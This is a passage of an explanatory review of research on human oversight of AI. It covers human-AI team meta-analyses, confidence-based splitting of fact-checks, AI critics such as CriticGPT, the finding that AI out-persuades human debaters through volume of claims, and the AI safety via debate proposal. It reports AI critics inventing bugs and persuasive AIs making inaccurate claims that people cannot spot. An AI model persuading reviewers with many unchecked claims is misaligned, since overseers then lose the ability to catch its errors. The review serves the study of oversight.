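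## When a person's corrections improve on the AI's answer

On average, people who work with an AI do better than they would alone, but worse than the better of the two would alone. Their corrections are most likely to improve on the AI's answer when they know something relevant that the AI doesn't and can tell which of its answers to doubt.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. On average, the combination did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

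People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One paper in the analysis used the same display and equally accurate AIs for several tasks. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

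Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The break-even condition also explains part of the pattern, because it is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but appeared to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

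Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence suggests that the losses have not disappeared. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same three researchers in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new to the analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

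Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. Removing outliers reduces the loss to −0.20. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Both analyses may slightly exaggerate the loss, because the researchers picked the better performer after seeing the scores. If a person and an AI are equally good, the combination is compared with whichever happened to score higher.

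In the newer analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance.

### Different mistakes and private information

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and a person is right 70% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, at least one of them is right 94% of the time, so the person's corrections could raise accuracy from 80% to at most 94%. If the person also gets wrong every question the AI gets wrong, their corrections can't improve on the AI's accuracy.

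Even when the person and the AI make mistakes independently, the person needs some way of knowing when to overrule the AI. The two disagree on 38% of questions. Only the AI is right on 24% of all questions, and only the person is right on 14%. A person who can't tell these cases apart does best by always deferring to the AI, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

A person who has information the AI lacks can make different mistakes from the AI and can have a way to tell when its answer is wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did.

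In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring explains that the AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists. Its predictions helped when it was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight overall. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement adds little evidence.

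People can also use private information badly by giving it the same weight whether or not it is useful. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises experiments on predicting demand by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who call this "naive advice weighting". For example, an algorithm might forecast sales of 100 umbrellas while a shop manager expects 200. A manager who always splits the difference will order 150, whether the higher figure comes from knowing about a local festival or from a hunch. In these experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from it. As the hiring experiment showed, that may not be enough if they also read a persuasive argument.

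The same introduction describes a field experiment that Kesavan and colleagues ran at a US car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92%. The benefit was greatest for high-margin products, products from large suppliers, and products with little past data for the algorithm to use.

### Splitting fact-checks between people and AI

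An AI's confidence can also indicate when a person is likely to help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using statements based on Wikipedia. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false, earning 35 cents for each correct answer. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

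People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it.

To see why, it helps to write probabilities as odds. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, a person should multiply the AI's odds by the odds from their own evidence. A simple model of how people actually combine them is

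final odds = (AI's odds)^*b* × (own odds)^*c*,

where ideal weighting makes *b* and *c* both equal to 1. The fact-checkers' estimated weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence. The radiologists' were 0.26 and 0.87.

Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1), while a person's own evidence suggests 30% (odds of 3 to 7). Combining the two correctly gives about 63%, so the person should answer "true". The fact-checkers' weights give about 44% and the radiologists' about 41%, so both would answer "false". The fact-checkers make this mistake mainly because they trust themselves too much, and the radiologists because they trust the AI too little.

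Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1 points. Of the statements the fact-checkers rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

People also spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, about 40% less on those it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This was a reasonable way to save effort and had little effect on the overall quality of their own evidence. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated below 25%, where people's own evidence pointed to the right answer about 2.7 percentage points less often.

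These results suggest letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to people. The table applies three of the accuracy estimates from the first stage to an invented set of 1,000 statements.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Number of statements | AI correct alone | People correct after seeing the probability | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 200 | 152 | 146 | AI |
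| 57% | 400 | 228 | 256 | Person |
| 81% | 400 | 324 | 316 | AI |
| Total | 1,000 | 704 | 718 | Split: 732 |

The split gets 732 of the 1,000 statements right, more than either the AI or people would if they decided them all, and people have to check only 400. It works by comparing the reviewer with the AI separately at each level of confidence.

In the second stage, the researchers tested such arrangements with new participants, who each judged 40 statements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided without human review.

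| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability for each statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

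The best split of statements between people and the AI was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, and it took people less than half as long as reviewing everything. Nearly all of the improvement came from deciding who should handle each statement. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. But if a person has to make every decision, for legal reasons for instance, seeing the AI's probability clearly helps.

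People's corrections add less when the AI is more accurate. The researchers used their measurements of how people respond to AI to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of statements between the model and people would send 13.9% to people and raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Having people decide every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people behave like the original participants, and they may understate the model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked were due to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

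The split also has a drawback that an accuracy figure doesn't show. In the invented example, the AI decides 600 statements without human review and gets 124 wrong. That is acceptable if all mistakes are equally bad, but if some would be much worse than others, an organisation should send those cases to people even when the AI is confident. A developer using the same method for a coding agent would also need a reliable probability that each change is correct.

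### Correcting a loan model

Loan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm by overruling it in a small number of cases. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu report a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They varied how much information was available and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four conditions, the combination outperformed either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

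Differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement, but not to better decisions. The useful disagreements came when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted, such as when it recommended rejecting an applicant but highlighted factors that mostly suggested the person would repay. Evaluators were more likely to overrule these recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did.

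Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the rationale made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often. The combination reduced wrongful rejections of qualified applicants without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu doesn't give the size of the reduction, so it's hard to say how many applicants benefited.

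Displayed reasoning had a better result here than in the hiring experiment, probably in part because the loan algorithm's rationale sometimes contained visible signs of a mistake, while nothing in the hiring AI's reasons indicated that a score was missing. But the researchers didn't control which recommendations contradicted themselves, so those cases may have differed in other ways. If contradictions reliably indicate weak recommendations, software could flag them for evaluators.

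Other lending data also suggests that private information helps reviewers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, such as an impression of how an owner runs the business. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

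A person can also make AI advice more useful without correcting it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that involving a human adviser did not change the quality of the AI's investment advice. But customers were more likely to follow the advice, especially on riskier investments, and were better off as a result, a benefit that an experiment measuring only the quality of the advice would have missed.

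### Better drafts without better final work

Professionals may not benefit from a better AI even when its unedited work is much better than theirs. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the economist Ali Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do tasks such as revising a financial report or writing a memo about a crisis. Each worked with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or without AI. Experts graded the results out of 7. For tasks that didn't require an agent, they also graded what each model produced on its own.

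People working alone scored about 3.5 on average. The models' scores working alone rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models scored above 6. But people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whether they had a weak model or a strong one. They improved on the weaker models' work but submitted worse work than the stronger models would have produced alone.

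Participants may never have seen the good drafts on which the models were scored. The models produced those drafts when given the whole task in one request, whereas a participant might have asked for help with one paragraph or left out important details. In that case, the mistake was in how the participant used the model, and better editing wouldn't fix it.

The grades may also have favoured the models' style. Experts can easily see whether a memo is polished and complete, but may not check every claim. If a participant removed a doubtful claim or cut a long answer down to what a manager needed, the work could have become more useful and still received a lower grade. Testing this would require graders to check accuracy separately, without knowing which work came straight from a model.

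Pay could have affected the results too. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if their work scored at least 5. This gave them a reason to finish quickly and no financial reason to raise a score from 5 to 6. But pay can't fully explain an average of 4.3, because submitting a strong model's work unchanged would often have earned the bonus.

The flat result is also less certain than it looks. The trial included only 13 models, and their average scores varied considerably, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect. When Merali registered the trial in May 2025, the plan was for five professions and 16 models. Merali listed grades among the main outcomes but didn't mention a comparison with the models' unedited work.

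Better models did improve edited work in an earlier trial with 300 professional translators. Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations and made them 12.3% faster. Translators can compare each sentence with the original, which may help them see what to keep. Even in the newer trial, people reached the same quality in about 8% less time with each year of progress in AI models, which benefits anyone paying for their time.

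### Dividing the work in breast screening

A large Swedish trial shows that a planned division of work can improve results while reducing people's workload. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

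Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Among about 106,000 women, screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In both groups, screening correctly cleared about 98.5% of women without cancer. In an earlier analysis of the trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

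Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening is catching dangerous cancers earlier. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful.

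The trial shows that the new arrangement did better than the existing one. It can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because it didn't have a group in which the AI worked alone. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the decision support.

The trial's design avoided some of the problems that make review unreliable. Radiologists didn't have to decide which mammograms deserved a second reader, and a low risk score didn't remove human reading altogether. They could also look for cancer in the image itself. Because they were reading images rather than an agent's reasoning, the trial provides little evidence about how well people would judge a case from an AI's account of it.

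## Questioning the AI and getting help from an AI critic

Making people think harder about an AI's answer can reduce overreliance, but those people also tend to reject more of its right answers, so accuracy hardly changes. AI critics find flaws that people miss, although they also report some that don't exist. The most promising help gives people evidence they can check themselves and leaves out the AI's verdict.

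### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", or ways of making people think before they rely on an AI. The idea and the name come from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression.

The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each one, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. With the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they either decided first and could then change their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

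| Support | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Copied the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, with no significant difference between the three designs. But when the AI was wrong, people who had to think first still did much worse than people who had no AI.

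Overall accuracy didn't improve either. People who had to think first caught more of the AI's errors, but the averages imply that they did worse when the AI was right. In those cases, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. People who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its review screen by user ratings could easily pick a bad one.

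In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested exercises that force people to think before they judge a language model's work. They asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving a verdict, one group had to pick out the assumptions behind each step of the plan from a list that included a false option. A second group had to say how the outcome would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

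Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. Users nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who did no exercise. This analysis may have coded right and wrong judgements backwards, since it also shows drafts with planted errors as easier to judge, when participants in fact did worse on them. If the coding is backwards, looking for assumptions did help, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

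### Exchanging reasons with the AI

Forced thinking gives people time to form their own view, but nobody examines it. In human-AI deliberation, the person and the AI both state their opinions and then discuss where they differ. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tried this with graduate admissions decisions, where the AI could also change its suggestion during the discussion. The results suggested that people became more accurate and relied on the AI more appropriately, but the study was exploratory. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes that the AI should build on reasons the person has already given, so the person isn't just reacting to a recommendation.

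In Socratic questioning, the AI asks questions that lead the person through the problem. It might ask whether a conclusion follows from a reason, while an ordinary explanation would state that it does. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which such questions made people better at recognising flawed claims. But Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, point out that the AI usually chooses the line of questioning. An AI that has overlooked an important fact is unlikely to ask about it.

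Tian and colleagues built a system that criticises a person's reasoning without revealing its own prediction. In their test, participants used eight facts about a house to predict whether it had sold for less than $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or more than $200,000. They also selected the facts that supported their prediction and said how confident they were.

For example, a participant predicts a high price because the house is large and in good condition, with 76% confidence. The AI estimates a 67% chance of a high price from those two facts alone. When it adds that the house has three bedrooms, its estimate rises to 78%. The system treats any change of more than four percentage points as a sign of a possible gap in the participant's argument, so it asks how their confidence would change if they considered the bedrooms. After they answer, it shows them the AI's 11-point change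 and a comparison with similar houses in the training data.

The system also looks for facts that weaken the participant's argument and for a strong case for a different price. The participant can revise the prediction after each stage.

The experiment had 402 participants in four groups. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation, explanation and confidence. A third saw evidence for and against each price but no recommendation, and the fourth received criticism of its reasoning. The groups with AI help received it on ten houses, and the AI's prediction was right for eight.

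| Result | Recommendation | Criticism of the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's wrong predictions (overreliance) | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with its right predictions (underreliance) | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand, out of 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

Criticism reduced overreliance by almost 13 percentage points but increased underreliance by 8. In both the criticism and recommendation groups, people were about 1.6 times as likely to disagree with a wrong prediction as with a right one. So criticism made people disagree with the AI more often but hardly improved their ability to tell when it was wrong. Given these rates, at most about 67% of final answers in the criticism group and 70% in the recommendation group could have been right, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the criticism group and any other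 group, including the people who worked alone.

"Overreliance" also has an unusual meaning here, because people in the criticism group never saw the AI's prediction. They counted as overreliant if they reached the same wrong answer as the AI, which could happen just because the house was misleading. Hiding the prediction probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, though. The group that saw evidence for and against each price didn't see the prediction either, but when its members first disagreed with the AI, they moved to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 24% in the criticism group.

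The criticism reduced overreliance only among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI, or had a university degree. In the criticism group, 75 of 102 people said they would prefer a plain recommendation, and 22 chose the criticism. Those who disliked the criticism complained of too much information and of doubting themselves, while those who liked it felt that the decision remained theirs. The criticism didn't make people better at predicting prices once the help ended.

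### The AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option to test it. People often do this job badly because they don't believe what they are saying, and their colleagues may dislike them for it. An AI can take the role without this social risk.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 138 groups of three that included a devil's advocate. Each group discussed three candidates for a faculty job in an online chat. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Each member's ratings favored a different candidate, so members had to share their private ratings to find the best one.

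An AI model read the chat whenever someone posted a message. It scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate. Its instructions were to score playing devil's advocate highly when members agreed quickly and nobody objected. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the model wrote the corresponding message. It didn't have the candidates' ratings, so it could suggest reconsidering an alternative but could not identify the best candidate.

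Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups that received shared messages also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without the AI.

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the devil's advocate, because the same AI also wrote summaries and encouraged quiet members. The scoring may also have exaggerated the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. The AI may have raised some groups' scores by helping a correct majority persuade the third member.

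*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o got members to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

A devil's advocate may still help people who disagree with the majority. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said the AI's objections made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw little point in the extra mental effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

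In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) tested an AI devil's advocate on work with no single right answer. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one third reflected on their own and another third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. The rest got objections from an AI agent that the researchers had told to be adversarial rather than polite. The agent posted four objections, each from the viewpoint of someone the design would affect. The student marked which objections were useful and which decisions were settled, and the agent then posted four more.

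| Average per student | Reflected alone | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective, out of 7 | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

One student had planned to prioritize requests from the site's most active users. After the agent objected that this could turn the site into a popularity contest, the student removed two features.

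Students edited more with either the agent or the written prompts than when they reflected alone. The differences between the agent and the prompts were small enough to be due to chance, so a good list of questions may provide much of the benefit. Nobody independently judged whether the revised designs were better. Han and Martelaro warn that students might treat an idea as tested once it has held up against the agent's objections, even though no real resident has seen it.

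### Critics that list flaws

A critic can spare a reviewer from finding every flaw alone, since checking a reported flaw is often easier than discovering it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. When one summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, the critic pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game, which a person can confirm by looking at the story.

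People found about 50% more flaws with the critic's help. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that someone had written to mislead. Larger models were better critics, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, the models sometimes detected that an answer was flawed but could not explain why, so a critic's failure to point out a flaw is weak evidence that the answer is sound. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them closed as models grew.

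OpenAI developed the idea further with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, recorded what they had done, and then rated critiques of the altered code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks that a file's address begins with those characters, but the address of a file in "/safedir2" begins with them too. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and explained how someone could exploit it.

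CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

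CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial details much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed, but they didn't know which setting would help reviewers most.

Contractors working with CriticGPT covered the serious problems about as thoroughly as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They were more thorough than contractors working alone but made more false complaints. This is probably because they started with CriticGPT's comments already on the screen and often deleted some, but less often added their own. They mostly filtered the comments, which can remove false alarms but can't add a bug that CriticGPT missed.

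McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people find problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported one. Some reviewers may also have been convinced by critiques that were wrong.

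The code in these tests was short and contained in a single file. An agent's work is harder for AI critics to check, and even the best AI monitor that Sun and colleagues tested on such work often missed the relevant evidence.

### When conversation persuades

People question an AI hoping to expose wrong answers, but each reply also gives the AI a chance to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive an AI can be. In their main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

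The AI changed opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. It beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though they had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written, the debaters were still about four points behind.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

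Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

This is a serious problem for a reviewer who hopes to expose an error by asking for more reasons. An AI can support a wrong answer with many plausible claims, and it makes more of them as the conversation goes on. However, the experiments don't show how often this happens in review. The researchers told the AI to persuade people, and an AI asked to examine its own answer might instead admit a mistake. The conversations were also about political opinions, which can't be checked against an answer key.

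The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who took part in a follow-up a median of ten months later. This decline does little to help a reviewer who has to decide whether to approve a payment or a medical treatment right after the conversation.

Limiting the length of an AI's replies might make it less persuasive without stopping the reviewer from asking questions. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether shorter replies help people judge whether an answer is right.

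### Evidence the person can check

A reviewer needs a way to test a claim without relying on the AI's word. When a CriticGPT comment points to a particular line, the reviewer can run the code and see whether it fails. A link to an outside source can let the reviewer check a factual claim. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, although sources could also make them less willing to ask follow-up questions. The comparison with similar houses in Tian and colleagues' system is less independent, because it uses the data that trained the AI. If a devil's advocate offers only arguments, the reviewer has to find the evidence.

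In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of AI help improve fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

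The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences, much like the split that Agarwal and colleagues tested, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work to see which helped with the uncertain sentences. Search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. When people saw only the search results and quotations, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%, 3.6 percentage points above the AI alone. If people handled the same 280 sentences, they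 must have been right on about 85% of them.

The result supports a warning in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Evidence alone isn't completely neutral, because the AI chooses what to search for and which passages to quote. But a person can read a quotation and disagree with the AI's conclusion, or run another search.

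When people checked sentences, evidence alone worked best on the uncertain ones, but a different kind of help worked best across the whole set. This may be because an AI's verdict is useful when it is usually right and misleading when it is close to a guess.

As people became better at fact-checking, however, the quotations and search results stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. An organisation that tests an assistant only on new reviewers could therefore keep using it after it has started to make reviewers less accurate.

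## People judging a debate between two AIs

In a debate, each AI gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them all alone. People have usually chosen the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing one expert argue for one side. They did best when the debaters could back their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine.

### How debate is supposed to work

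*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

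"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but can still assess the last reply. If the first AI then switches to Hawaii, it loses, because it has failed to defend Alaska.

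This rule keeps debates short. The full case for Bali would include the weather, the beaches, the cost and much else, but the debate follows only one line of argument. If both AIs are skilled, the judge can assume that each has raised its best objection, so the outcome of that one line is evidence about the rest of the case.

A short debate can also settle a dispute about a long argument. Suppose two AIs disagree about the final balance of an account after 1,000 transactions, and the judge has time to check only one sum. The first AI states its balance after transaction 500. If the second AI accepts that figure, the disputed step must come later; if not, it must come earlier. They then split the disputed half in the same way. After about ten rounds (2¹⁰ is 1,024), they disagree about a single transaction, which the judge can check. A million transactions would take about twenty rounds.

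Irving and colleagues describe the general case with a formula. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge sides with the first AI after seeing question *q*, the first AI's statement *x* and the second AI's reply *y*. With perfect play, the first AI wins if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

meaning that it can make some statement to which no reply succeeds. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

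Irving and colleagues then replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve only the problems in the class P. With one adviser, it can also solve those in NP, where a correct answer is easy to check once someone has found it. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since people don't judge arguments as reliably as a program checks a sum.

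The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the account example, the assumption holds if the honest AI knows the correct balance at every point, because it can then trace the false figure back to where it first appears. If the assumption holds in general, an AI's best strategy is to tell the truth and look for flaws in its opponent's claims. Experiments are needed to test whether it holds for human judges.

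### Debates about hidden stories

The first experiments used people in place of the AIs, because language models were still poor at arguing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and to pick short quotations as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could search the whole story.

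Workers did worst with only the story and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help further. This may have been because neither writer had responded to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a rebuttal to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

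These judges could look for the answer themselves, so the debaters had less to contribute. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. The debaters had read it and could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and end the debate at any time.

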